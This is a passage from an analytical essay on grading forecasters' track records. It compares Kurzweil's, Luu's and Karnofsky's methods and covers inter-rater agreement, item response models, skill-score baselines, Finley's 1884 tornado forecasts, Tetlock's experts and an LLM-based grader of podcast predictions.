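A rough calculation separates the effect of the list from the effect of the graders. The volunteers accepted 43 percent of the statements about 2009 and 24 percent of those about 2019. If they had graded Luu's list at the same rates, treating all the entries for earlier dates like those for 2009, they would have accepted about 31 percent of it. So about 12 of the 79 points between Kurzweil's 86 percent and Luu's 7 percent come from the different list, and the other 67 come from the graders. Kurzweil was 43 points more generous than the volunteers, and Luu was 24 points stricter.

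The graders' figures also reflect differences in how each of them split and worded the forecasts. Luu is stricter partly because he gives no credit for "weakly true". But even if only the volunteers' verdicts of "true" count, the same calculation gives 18 percent, still well above his figure.

Luu argues that Armstrong's percentages are too high because volunteers could skip statements, so adding up all their assessments gives some statements more weight than others. He averaged the scores for each 2019 statement and found that only 3 of the 105 averages rounded to "true". The objection about skipping has some merit for the 2009 grading, which had three assessments per statement, but little for 2019, when most people graded everything and leaving out the four who skipped statements made no real difference.

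Averaging also pulls scores towards the middle. If 25 of 34 graders mark a statement "true" (1) and 9 mark it "weakly false" (4), the average is 1.8, which rounds to "weakly true" even though nearly three quarters of the graders marked it "true". The same happens with failed forecasts. Half of all the assessments for 2019 were "false", but only 32 of the 105 averages (30 percent) were close enough to 5 to count as false.

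The volunteers' figures are the best available estimates, because several people graded each statement under rules Armstrong had written beforehand. However, the volunteers were recruited on a few websites. Between a third and a half of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 probably came true in some form, as did about a quarter of those for 2019.

### Grading one's own forecasts

Other futurists who grade themselves also tend to do well. In the blog post *more on technological forecasting accuracy*, a futurist judged 66 percent of his own team's forecasts from the 1990s correct and 22 percent essentially correct. Luu describes another who gave himself 5 out of 10, while most commenters on the forum Hacker News gave him 0 or, at best, 1.

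Self-graders are not always lenient. Luu gave the programmer Steve Yegge 4.5 out of 9 for forecasts from 2004, or between 7 and 8 if getting the direction right was enough. Yegge thought that readers had been a little too generous. The State of AI Report is strict about dates. In 2018 it forecast that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip makers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. It marked this a miss in 2019, and the verdict stands, although chips were at the centre of American export controls by 2022.

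The authors of the report never edit a forecast after publishing it, and they print a reason for each verdict so that readers can challenge it. They also advise readers to be suspicious of the partial hits, which are the verdicts where self-graders have the most freedom. They use the category when an event happened at the wrong size, when a trend came through a different company, or when a figure approached a threshold without crossing it. Their 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses give different hit rates depending on how one counts the partial ones:

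| A partial hit counts as | All 69 forecasts | The 10 made in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A miss | 33/69 = 48% | 2/10 = 20% |
| Half a hit | 39.5/69 = 57% | 4.5/10 = 45% |
| Nothing (left out) | 33/56 = 59% | 2/5 = 40% |
| A full hit | 46/69 = 67% | 7/10 = 70% |

The first three methods differ by 11 points over the whole record and by 25 points for the forecasts made in 2025, five of which were partial hits. The strict figure of 48 percent is the easiest to defend, because every partial hit failed a condition that the authors had chosen themselves. Half credit assumes that each partial hit was worth exactly half a success, which nothing in the data supports. Leaving out the partial hits is worse, because it removes forecasts based on how they turned out.

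### Making verdicts that others can check

The most useful precaution is to write the criteria before looking up what happened. For the forecast about chips, a researcher might decide that "commonly used" means at least a quarter of all chips sold in 2009, according to industry sales figures. Another researcher might choose a tenth. Either threshold is arbitrary, but neither researcher can adjust it after seeing the sales figures, and readers can work out whether a different one would change the verdict. The criteria should also name the country, the deadline, any extra time allowed and the source of the data.

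Graders need to read the text around a forecast as well as the forecast itself. In 1949 the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein forecast that space travel would arrive in much less than fifty years. Read alone, the forecast came true in 1961, when the first astronauts flew. Arb's coders marked it wrong because Heinlein had just described an old woman who has moved to the Moon, so he evidently meant travel for ordinary people.

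Having different people extract and grade the forecasts helps with grading as well as sampling, because someone who has read a whole book by Kurzweil will probably have an opinion of him and may remember passages that make a doubtful sentence look better or worse. At least two other people should grade every forecast without seeing each other's verdicts. The researcher should report how often the graders agreed before they discussed their differences.

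Simple agreement can be misleading, because graders who mark most forecasts false will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of forecasts on which two graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each marks 80 of 100 forecasts false and 20 true, and they agree on 84. By chance they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.68)/0.32 = 0.5, which means that agreement of 84 percent is only half of the possible improvement over chance. A related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, can handle many graders who each skip some forecasts, as Armstrong's did.

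Graders can agree with each other and still all be too generous. A researcher can test for this by asking one group to grade each forecast and another to grade its opposite. If 60 percent of the first group accept "these chips are commonly used" and 55 percent of the second accept "these chips are not commonly used", the total is 115 percent. The two statements can't both be true, so at least some graders are accepting vague wording too readily.

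Some forecasts will remain undecidable, and the researcher should say how many. Armstrong's volunteers chose "cannot decide" in 58 of their 531 assessments of the 2009 forecasts. The forecasts' hit rate is 43 percent if none of those 58 count as true, 54 percent if all do, and 48 percent if they are left out. Kurzweil's review has no such category, so he had to place every ambiguous forecast somewhere between correct and wrong.

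Publishing the verdicts lets other people correct them. Luu praises Arb for checking its coders' work and paying a bounty to anyone who found a wrongly graded forecast. He still disagreed with some of the results. For example, Arb graded a statement that something "may well" happen as clearly right, but Luu doesn't consider that a forecast.

### Ninety percent of which code?

Even a recent forecast with a number and a deadline can be hard to grade. One example is Dario Amodei's forecast about code, which Keenable counts as a miss. In March 2025 he told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months, and that within twelve months it may be writing essentially all of it. A rule like Mullins's would exclude the second statement because of the word "may", but the first is a plain forecast with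 a final deadline of September 2025.

If "the code" means all code that people and machines write, the forecast failed, because the estimates for major companies that Keenable relies on are far below 90 percent.

If the forecast was about Anthropic's own code, a strict grader would have to mark it undecided until she found the share for September 2025, the deadline. The company's figure of over 90 percent is for September 2026, a year later.

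The verdicts change again if Amodei gets the two extra years that Armstrong allowed Kurzweil. His forecast is then a hit for Anthropic's code and remains open until September 2027 for all code. But two years was a fifth of the length of Kurzweil's ten-year forecast, and it is four times the length of Amodei's six-month one. Mullins's allowance of 30 percent would extend Amodei's deadline by less than two months, to early November 2025. Under that rule, the forecast is still a miss for all code and still undecided for Anthropic's.

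Armstrong's question about who could have profited helps to choose between the readings. Amodei meant programming in general, and a software company that believed him in March 2025 might have stopped hiring programmers that summer. But in September most large companies would still have needed people to write most of their code. The fairest verdict is therefore a miss, with a note that his own company reached the figure no more than about a year late.

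Even the narrow reading depends on how a grader measures the share of code that AI wrote. The grader could count lines or completed changes, and could include or exclude code that engineers later threw away. If Amodei had forecast that AI would write 90 percent of the lines added to Anthropic's products in September 2025, a single published number would have been enough to grade the forecast.

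## Choosing which forecasters to judge

Whether we can learn anything about other experts by carefully grading Ray Kurzweil's forecasts depends on why somebody chose him. The economist Tyler Cowen has raised this point against people who try to foresee the distant future. He wants to know how good past thinkers were at it, and doesn't want a sample of those who are "famous because they got some big things right". Karnofsky took up the challenge in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, while he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy.

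Luck alone can give a forecaster a perfect record. If 1,000 people guess ten yes-or-no events by tossing coins, about one will get all ten right. If 20 of the thousand instead have real skill and are right 80 percent of the time, about two of those 20 will get all ten right, as will about one of the 980 guessers, so about 69 percent of the people with perfect records are skilled. If only five of the thousand are skilled, that share falls to 36 percent. A perfect record is therefore evidence of skill, but the probability that a forecaster with one is skilled also depends on how common skill is in the whole group.

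The people with perfect records will also disappoint anyone who hires them, because on the next ten events they will get only about seven right on average if 20 of the thousand were skilled, and about six if only five were. A researcher can avoid the problem by choosing people for a reason unrelated to their accuracy. If she has already noticed someone because he was right, she can still score the forecasts he makes after that.

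Choosing the loudest forecasters gives a biased sample. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects "the loudest public predictions about AI", but it had only eleven by September 2026. Five had come due, and only one of those had come true, the forecast of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The four misses include Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists, which was ten years old and already notorious. A hit rate of 20 percent in such a collection mostly reflects which forecasts become notorious.

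### Three science fiction writers

Karnofsky wanted people who had forecast things somewhat like advances in AI, who had probably put some thought into their forecasts, and whose fame had nothing to do with being right. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He vaguely remembered the phrase "the Big Three of science fiction", searched for it and took the names that came up. He then looked briefly at their forecasts to check that they were relevant. This check could have biased the selection, but he writes that he hasn't looked at anyone else's forecasts this way and then dropped them.

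Some readers doubted that the choice of the Big Three was blind to their foresight. One suggested that novels whose future soon looked ridiculous were less likely to become classics, so the three may owe part of their standing to foresight. Another pointed out that Asimov wrote a lot of popular science and was well known as a futurologist. These objections are reasonable, but Heinlein's results suggest that a writer could join the Big Three without much foresight.

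Arb gathered 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three men's non-fiction. It left out their fiction because a novelist needn't believe in the world he invents. Arb's staff searched the files for wording typical of forecasts and also read through them by hand. Contractors helped them grade the forecasts as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". Most forecasts had no clear date, so Arb generally assumed the average horizon of the same writer's dated forecasts, which makes the horizons rough. Karnofsky reports only forecasts for 30 or more years ahead.

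Arb also gave each forecast a difficulty rating from 1 to 5, a guess at how far it departed from what people thought at the time:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Most people knew it already |
| 2 | Experts agreed on it |
| 3 | A guess, but in line with existing trends |
| 4 | Went further than the trend, or was strangely specific |
| 5 | "Prescient": there was no trend to extend |

Karnofsky gives the results for all forecasts and for those rated 4 or 5. Subtracting one from the other gives the results for the easier ones. He calculates hit rates without the ambiguous forecasts, and the last column counts those as misses:

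| Writer | Rated 1 to 3 | Rated 4 or 5 | All | All, ambiguous ones as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 13 of 31 (42%) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 23 of 52 (44%) | 23 of 66 (35%) |
| Clarke | 115 of 253 (45%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 129 of 277 (47%) | 129 of 325 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 18 of 43 (42%) | 1 of 17 (6%) | 19 of 60 (32%) | 19 of 67 (28%) |

The three men did almost equally well on the easier forecasts. Heinlein's low overall rate comes entirely from the hard ones, where he got one in 17 right. Asimov and Clarke have similar overall rates, but Karnofsky is more impressed by Asimov because 42 percent of his forecasts were hard, compared with only 9 percent of Clarke's. In 1964 Asimov forecast that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use their phone screens to study documents and read passages from books. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a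 foot or two above the road.

Karnofsky called Asimov impressive, Heinlein unserious and Clarke solid though hard to judge. Overall, he judged that their record "looks ... fine". Leech (2022), who wrote Arb's report, reached much the same view in *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, writing that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

### Ratings made in hindsight

Asimov's and Clarke's hard forecasts came true more often than their easy ones, the opposite of what one would expect. The differences are small enough to be chance, but the rating scale may have contributed. The scorers knew how things had turned out, and the top rating is called "prescient", a word people normally use for forecasts that came true. A scorer may think Asimov's phone screen prescient but find an equally bold failed forecast silly.

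Albright's grading of Kahn and Wiener's 100 forecasts for the year 2000 explicitly combined difficulty and outcome, so the grades don't separate how bold a forecast was from whether it came true. According to Open Philanthropy, eight experts rated each forecast on a five-point scale. The top grade, "Bingo", was for a remarkable prediction that had come true, and the next, "Okay", was for a good one that had come true. The lowest, "What?", was for forecasts so bad that the expert wondered what the forecasters had been thinking.

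Difficulty ratings also change when someone reviews them. In 1964 Clarke forecast that by about 2000 people would be able to do business from Tahiti or Bali as well as from London. When Karnofsky drafted his post, this forecast was in his strictest group, which contains only hard, dated forecasts about technology. Arb then lowered its difficulty to 3. Karnofsky disagreed, finding it more impressive than any of Clarke's forecasts still rated 4. The strictest group has 13 of Clarke's forecasts and 10 of Asimov's, so a few such changes would alter the hit rates a good deal.

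A better method would be to have one group rate the difficulty of the forecasts before another looks up the outcomes. The raters would need to work from documents of the time, such as engineers' writing about telephones in 1964. They would still know roughly what happened, but they could at least cite a source for each rating.

### Futurists from a list, and others from memory

Dan Luu took his forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He names fourteen people from it and discusses eight. He left out two as not notable enough, and four because they had made few forecasts he could find or grade, or were not really trying to predict anything. Only three of the eight had made enough checkable forecasts for a meaningful accuracy rate. Patrick Dixon got 10 percent right, Kurzweil 7 percent and the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent. Luu graded one of Kaku's books from the beginning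 to somewhere in the middle, so that he couldn't pick out the embarrassing passages.

Using a list someone else made protects against the researcher's bias, but the list can be biased too. Wikipedia's editors chose people known for striking visions of the future, who may well be bolder and less careful than other experts. Luu suggests how someone can become famous for such visions without being accurate. A futurist who makes 500 forecasts and gets 4 percent right can advertise 20 successes, and hardly anyone will look up the other 480 forecasts.

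Because everyone on the list did badly, Luu couldn't learn from it what good forecasters do differently. So he added people he remembered as accurate: the programmer Steve Yegge, the economist Bryan Caplan, and Bill Gates and other Microsoft leaders of the 1990s. He warned that choosing from memory could introduce several biases. He had a good answer to this concern in Yegge's case, because Yegge had continued to be right after Luu first noticed him.

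The Microsoft leaders are a weaker case. Luu judged them by memos that became public through the legal case against the company, and he admired how well they had foreseen the importance of the web. The memos had no timetable, so he rated the leaders' general vision instead of calculating a hit rate. Luu thinks the leaders' deep knowledge of the subject made the difference, but he also quotes Steve Ballmer, a later Microsoft chief with equally good information, who said the iPhone had no chance of a significant market share. Someone who picked Microsoft forecasts from memory after that remark became famous could easily have concluded that inside knowledge is useless.

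### Why one verdict was "fine" and the other "poor"

Luu thinks that Karnofsky graded too leniently. Arb put near misses and ambiguous forecasts in one group, which Karnofsky excluded, whereas Luu counts a near miss as a miss. Counting the whole group as misses lowers the three writers' pooled hit rate from 44 to 37 percent. This is stricter than Luu's rule, because some of those forecasts really were ambiguous, but 37 percent is still far above 10 percent. Luu accepts that the writers did much better than the futurists.

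His more serious objection is that many of the forecasts Arb marked right were too vague to grade. One was a string of questions about whether computers would make professional sport less interesting. The person who collected Arb's data agreed that most of the entries were much less clear than the questions forecasters answer today. Arb also corrected some grades when readers complained. Heinlein had forecast that a continent-wide radar network with an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb first marked this right, then changed it to ambiguous after a reader objected that it was wrong.

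A reply to Luu argued that his strictness hides useful differences. Someone who forecasts an unlikely event for 2010 that happens in 2011 is wrong in a very different way from someone whose event never happens. Luu accepts that near misses are worth scoring, but separately. He also gives no credit for boldness when only a forecaster's cautious forecasts succeed. He imagines two people who each make 40 safe forecasts and get 7 right, one of whom also makes 22 wild forecasts that all fail. It would be odd to rank the one who made the wild forecasts higher for being daring. Heinlein's record is close to that person's, since all but one of his 19 successes were easy.

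Luu and Karnofsky were also answering different questions. Luu wanted to know whether he could rely on what a futurist says, and the answer is clearly no if the forecasts come true one time in ten. Karnofsky wanted to know whether thoughtful people's bold forecasts come true often enough to deserve attention. He notes that hit rates of 40 to 50 percent keep turning up, including about 45 percent for Kahn and Wiener. Muehlhauser concluded that Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident, because he read their forecasts as 90 to 95 percent certain. Karnofsky agrees that past forecasters were overconfident, but says they could still make interesting forecasts with a fair chance of being right.

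Karnofsky's argument is weaker when he turns to the present. He had been arguing that AI could make this the most important century in history, so a good record for past futurists suited him. He thinks today's forecasts about AI deserve more trust than Asimov's because the forecasters have spent thousands of hours on their reports, surveyed hundreds of researchers and trained themselves in calibration. Luu answers that stating a probability doesn't make a guess better informed, and that success with vague forecasts is little evidence of success with precise ones. I expect effort to help somewhat, but the scores of three novelists can't show how much.

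### A forecaster graded after he became known

Daniel Kokotajlo is the clearest recent example of a forecaster whom people examined because he had been right. His 2021 essay, *What 2026 looks like*, came out more than a year before ChatGPT. It describes his method, which was to write a history of 2022, then write 2023 as if that history had happened, and so on. After events had made the essay look prophetic, *Introducing AI 2027* described him with the line "He got it all right", then immediately listed some things he had got wrong.

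In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, Spicer graded the essay with Arb's scales, in about an hour and mostly by intuition. Added up correctly, his figures for each year give 19 forecasts right, 9 partly right and 7 wrong:

| Year | Right | Partly right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| **All** | **19** | **9** | **7** | **54%** |

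The decline is expected in a story where each year builds on the one before. Kokotajlo's forecast that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations impressed Spicer. A reader pointed out that xAI trained Grok-2 that year with about 3 × 10²⁵. Kokotajlo also expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024 as new factories opened. Spicer counted seven that had opened since 2022, of which three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI and none could make the most advanced ones.

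Spicer also compared Kokotajlo with Asimov. On a scale from 0 for wrong to 2 for right, Asimov averaged 0.82 and Kokotajlo 1.43, though Kokotajlo's average is 1.34 when calculated from Spicer's yearly figures. Spicer then multiplied each forecast's grade by its difficulty to get what Arb calls "smartness", which averaged 3.37 for Kokotajlo and 2.50 for Asimov. He calls the comparison "somewhat unfair" because Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average, while the forecasts Spicer graded from Kokotajlo's essay covered the next three and a half years.

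The averages also give some evidence in Asimov's favour. Dividing smartness by correctness gives the average difficulty of the forecasts that succeeded, with partial successes counting half. It is about 3.0 for Asimov and 2.4 for Kokotajlo, so Asimov's successes were more surprising. But smartness is a flawed measure because it rewards long shots, since a wrong forecast scores 0 however wild it was. Someone who gets three in ten of the hardest forecasts right averages 3.0 for smartness, more than the 2.0 of someone who is always right about what everybody knows.

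Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the rest of the essay with Kokotajlo in an interview and called his predictions "frighteningly accurate". Kokotajlo had expected models to reason at length before answering and AI assistants to take off in 2026. He had also expected a flood of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological worlds. He now thinks he was probably wrong about those two, though he isn't sure how much propaganda goes unnoticed. He says he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

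Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, sorted the claims by subject and found that those about technology had held up, but most of those about politics and culture had not. Spicer got a similar impression from skimming his own grades. Readers who trust Kokotajlo because of the essay therefore have better reason to trust his forecasts of what AI will be able to do than his forecasts of how governments will respond.

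His next forecasts are a fairer test of his skill, because nobody picked them for having come true. In 2025 he and his colleagues published AI 2027, a scenario with many numbers in it. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress on the measures they had forecast was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and a preliminary update in July raised this to about 75 percent. At 75 percent, developments that the scenario fits into twelve months take sixteen. They were grading their own forecasts, but the result is unflattering.

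Todd looked at other people's forecasts over roughly the same period. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Kokotajlo erred in the same direction as the company leaders. Checking whether he did better than they did would require questions that all of them had answered.

### Who else was forecasting 2026

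If many people wrote detailed forecasts of 2026 in 2021, at least one was likely to do well. Suppose 30 people had written such essays, and each had an independent 1 in 10 chance of being as accurate as Kokotajlo. There would be a 96 percent chance that at least one of them was that accurate, and that person's essay would be the one we read now.

Part of a comparison group already exists. Kokotajlo wrote the essay for the *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)*, which he organised with Katja Grace to get people to write their own stories of the future. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) describes a continuing effort to collect such stories, and AI Impacts' *Fiction relevant to AI futurism* (2021) lists them among other works. A researcher could take every story on the list as it stood in October 2021, pull out the dated claims and grade them as Spicer graded Kokotajlo's. She would probably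 have to exclude many stories, because the project asked for plausible futures, not necessarily ones the writers expected.

Kokotajlo recalls that acquaintances at Anthropic and OpenAI told him in 2021 that his essay seemed about right, though they wrote nothing themselves. A small, well-informed circle may therefore have shared some of his foresight, and his contribution was to write it down with dates. The wider field was less well informed, since the AI researchers who answered the 2022 survey expected many milestones to come later than they did.

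### When people answered different questions

Asimov and Kokotajlo are hard to compare because they answered different questions, and raw scores depend heavily on the questions. A forecaster who wrongly says 80 percent for events that are 95 percent likely has an expected Brier score of 0.07. A forecaster who correctly says 50 percent for events that are 50 percent likely has an expected score of 0.25, which is more than three times as bad even though he made no mistake.

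People who choose their own questions can raise their success rate by picking favorable ones. Caplan reports that he has won all 23 of his public bets. He mostly waits until someone says something unrealistic and bets against it, once at odds of 100 to 1. He was also lucky at least once. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left a month after the deadline. His record is good evidence that he can recognize a bad bet. But as Luu points out, someone who works this way will never forecast a big change until it is nearly certain.

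The simplest remedy is to compare people only on questions that both of them answered. When few questions overlap, a researcher can use an item response model. Psychologists developed these models for tests, to compare pupils who had answered different questions. The simplest version gives each forecaster an ability θ and each question a difficulty b:

chance of being right = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

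The model uses people who answered both sets of questions to estimate how much harder one set is than the other. Suppose Elena is right on 80 percent of an easy set, and Farid on 50 percent of a hard set. Gina answered both sets and was right on 90 percent of the easy one and 50 percent of the hard one. Her odds of being right fell from 9 to 1 on the easy set to 1 to 1 on the hard set, so the model divides a forecaster's odds by nine when moving from the easy set to the hard one. Elena's odds of 4 to 1 would therefore become 4 to 9 on the hard set, or about 31 percent, while Farid would get 90 percent on the easy set. Farid is the better forecaster, although his raw score is 30 points lower.

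In practice, these models use many people's forecasts to estimate every forecaster's ability and every question's difficulty at once. They often also estimate how well each question separates good forecasters from bad ones. Bo and colleagues (2017) adapted the approach to forecasts stated as probabilities, using geopolitical questions from a forecasting tournament that Tetlock helped to run. Tournaments suit the method because thousands of people choose from one list of questions.

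The simple version of the model assumes that a person is equally able in every subject, but Kokotajlo did better on technology than on politics. It also assumes that people's reasons for skipping a question are unrelated to whether they would have got it right. Caplan skips the bets he might lose, so the model would overrate him.

Archives have too few people like Gina. If only Asimov made a certain forecast and it failed, the model gives no way to tell whether the question was hard or Asimov was careless. That is why Arb had to ask people to guess the difficulty. Even Asimov's and Clarke's forecasts about Mars, which interested them both, barely overlap. Asimov forecast in 1964 that nobody would have landed there by 2014, and Clarke forecast in 1949 that robot explorers would be all over the planet by 1983. A researcher applying the model to an archive should look for subjects on which many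 people gave dated answers to nearly the same question, such as when someone would first walk on the Moon.

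## What an expert has to beat: choosing the baseline

Even when only one expert answered a question, a researcher can compare her with a baseline, because a simple rule can usually answer the question too. The usual measure is the skill score, which gives the expert's improvement over the baseline as a share of the greatest improvement possible:

skill score = (expert's score − baseline's score) / (perfect score − baseline's score)

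An expert who only matches the baseline has a skill score of 0, a perfect one scores 1, and one who does worse than the baseline scores below 0. The Canadian intelligence analysts, for example, had a Brier score of 0.074, against 0.240 for the overall-frequency baseline. A perfect Brier score is 0, so their skill score was (0.074 − 0.240)/(0 − 0.240), or 0.69.

### Finley's tornadoes

In the spring of 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast twice a day whether conditions in each of 18 American districts were favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes. When he graded himself, he treated these as forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado". Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, adds up the results:

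| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| **Total** | **51** | **2,752** | **2,803** |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6 percent of the time. Two months after Finley published his results, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who always said "no tornado" would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2 percent of the time. Finley's skill against that baseline is (2,708 − 2,752)/(2,803 − 2,752) = −44/51, or −0.86.

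That comparison makes Finley's work look worse than useless because it counts a false alarm as being just as bad as a missed tornado, which favors a rule that would never have warned anyone. A tornado followed 28 percent of Finley's warnings and less than 1 percent of his other forecasts. Suppose a railway with depots in every district can protect them for a tenth of what a tornado would cost it. If it never takes precautions, it suffers 51 losses. If it follows Finley, it pays for precautions 100 times, which costs as much as 10 losses, and suffers the 23 losses he missed, for a total of 33. Taking precautions every time would cost as much as 280 losses. Following Finley is the cheapest of the three policies as long as precautions cost between about 1 and 28 percent of the loss.

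Gilbert thought Finley deserved credit for something harder than calm weather, so he left out the correct "no tornado" forecasts. That leaves the 123 occasions on which a tornado happened or Finley forecast one, and he was right on 28 of them, or 23 percent. Gilbert then allowed for luck. Someone who issued 100 warnings at random would have hit about 100 × 51/2,803 = 1.8 tornadoes, so his measure is

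(28 − 1.8) / (123 − 1.8) = 0.216

This has the same form as the skill score, with chance as the baseline.

In November 1884 the philosopher Charles Peirce proposed scoring Finley's tornado forecasts by taking the share of tornadoes he predicted and subtracting the share of quiet periods in which he raised a false alarm. Finley's score is 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.523. Anyone who always makes the same forecast scores 0.

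Gilbert's measure penalizes false alarms much more heavily than Peirce's. If Finley had raised twice as many false alarms, Gilbert's measure would have dropped from 0.216 to 0.130, but Peirce's only from 0.523 to 0.497, because Peirce divides the false alarms by the large number of quiet periods. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Rare and severe event forecast verification*, argue that Peirce's is the only score in the literature that meets all three of their requirements for forecasts of rare disasters. It suits people who fear a missed tornado far more than a false alarm, but Gilbert's would be better for a town that stops listening after too many false alarms.

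Even if a grader counts only the share of correct forecasts, the choice of baseline can determine whether a forecaster appears skilled. Someone who issued 100 warnings at random across Finley's 2,803 tornado forecasts would have been right 94.7 percent of the time. Finley improved on chance by 36 percent, a skill score of +0.36, according to *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page by Australian weather researchers at CAWCR. Measured against issuing no warnings at all, his score for the same forecasts is −0.86.

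### What each baseline tests

The right baseline depends on what a researcher wants to know about the expert:

| Baseline | The forecast it gives | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Every listed answer is equally likely | The expert knows something |
| No change | Next year will be like this year | She can see some changes coming |
| Past frequency | The event will happen as often as it used to | She can tell when it is more likely than usual |
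| Trend | The figure will keep moving at its recent pace | She knows more than the graph shows |
| Informed lay people | The typical answer of educated non-specialists | Her training helps |
| Rival experts | The typical answer of her colleagues | She is a better choice than they are |
| Market prices | The odds or price on the day of the forecast | Someone could have profited from listening to her |

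Chance is a popular baseline for practical reasons. EUMeTrain's *Heidke Skill Score (HSS)*, from a training site for weather forecasters, notes that it is easy to compute and relatively easy to beat, while "no change" and past frequency need additional data. Comparing skill scores across different sets of data is less safe than the page claims, because the formula accounts for how well the baseline did but not for how predictable the events were, so a skill of 0.2 would be poor for tomorrow's temperature but remarkable for the next decade's wars.

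Simple forecasting rules can be hard to beat. *Some historical evaluations of forecasting* describes three competitions between statistical methods, with results published in 1982, 1993 and 2000, the last covering 3,003 data series. In all three, complicated methods were not necessarily more accurate than simple ones, and combining the forecasts of several methods gave better results, on average, than using the methods individually. Machine-learning methods have done better in later competitions, but a fair baseline for a forecaster of 1970 is a method available in 1970.

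Lay forecasts can also be hard to beat when many are combined. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to create, combined forecasts from many people who could search the internet but were not necessarily experts in the subject, and it beat the other entrants in a contest run by an American intelligence research agency. Averaging cancels out many individual mistakes, so a researcher who wants to know whether training helps should compare one expert with one typical lay person. A researcher deciding whether to hire an expert or run a poll should compare the expert with the lay average.

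Market prices have an advantage as a baseline because they were recorded at the time. American newspapers printed betting odds on presidential elections long before modern polling, and anyone can still look them up.

### Tetlock's experts against a chimpanzee

When people say that experts do no better than chance, they are usually referring to *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock's 2005 book on his study of about 28,000 forecasts from 284 political experts. As Muehlhauser explains, every question came with a fixed list of answers that covered all the possibilities, so Tetlock knew how often a "dart-throwing chimp" would be right. Random guessing would be right half the time on whether a president will still be in office on a given date, and a third of the time on whether a country's borders will expand, contract or stay the same.

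The average expert was slightly more accurate than the chimp, which guesses at random, and slightly less accurate than simple rules that predicted more of the same. Both results can hold because the simple rules are harder to beat. Suppose that on three-way questions things stay the same half the time, and an expert is right 40 percent of the time. The chimp is right a third of the time, so the expert's skill against it is (40 − 33.3)/(100 − 33.3) = 0.10. Always predicting "no change" is right 50 percent of the time, so the expert's skill against that rule is (40 − 50)/(100 − 50) = −0.20.

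The average also combines two kinds of expert who performed very differently. Those Tetlock called hedgehogs explained everything with one big idea, often judged events certain or impossible, and did clearly worse than the chimp. The foxes, who drew on many sources and were much less sure of themselves, beat the chimp and sometimes the simple rules, though not by much.

Popular accounts seldom mention that Tetlock also tested non-experts. In his book, Berkeley undergraduates who had read short briefings did much worse than the experts, while specialists forecasting outside their own field did about as well as those inside it. These results favor trusting a professor of politics over a student, though the professor's particular specialty seems to add little. Someone with good data on the past could make forecasts without consulting either of them.

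These comparisons also depend on the questions Tetlock asked. Muehlhauser thinks some things, such as which party will hold the majority two elections from now, probably can't be predicted better than chance. On such questions even a perfect analyst would only tie with the chimp. If half the questions were like that, an expert with a skill of 0.2 on the other half would get only about 0.1 overall. Muehlhauser also looked into the common claim that the experts' accuracy declined towards chance five years ahead, and found that it declined by less than he had assumed.

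### A coin that never had to think of a claim

In 2025 a software developer built a system to grade the predictions on the All-In podcast, whose four hosts discuss business and politics. The system transcribes the episodes and extracts the predictions, then a language model searches the web and marks each prediction right, wrong, ambiguous or too early to judge. The developer concluded that most of the hosts hardly did better than a coin flip. To check for bias, he graded the predictions with two models, GPT-5.1 and Grok-4.1, which agreed on 89 percent of the right and wrong verdicts.

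A coin flip is a sensible baseline for Tetlock's yes-or-no questions, but not for a podcast, where the hosts come up with their own claims. Someone who marked each claim true or false by flipping a coin would be right half the time, whatever the claims were. But a host who says that a particular company will go public by June has picked one statement from thousands he could have made, most of them false.

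A hit rate of 50 percent can therefore come from a very good forecaster or a very bad one. Here are three imaginary hosts who each make 100 forecasts and get 50 right:

| The host's forecasts | Hits that an informed outsider would expect | Actual hits | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bold ones, each with a 20% chance | 20 | 50 | 0.38 |
| 50 with a 10% chance and 50 with a 90% chance | 50 | 50 | 0 |
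| 100 safe ones, each with an 80% chance | 80 | 50 | −1.50 |

The All-In grading has no column for what an outsider would have expected, so it can't distinguish these hosts or explain why one host's hit rate rose from 40 percent for his 2020 forecasts to 68 percent for those from 2025. He may have become a better forecaster, or he may have started making safer claims. The system had also graded his 2025 forecasts by that November, so they had all come due within months. The agreement between the two models doesn't help either, because it concerns only whether the forecasts came true, not how surprising they were.

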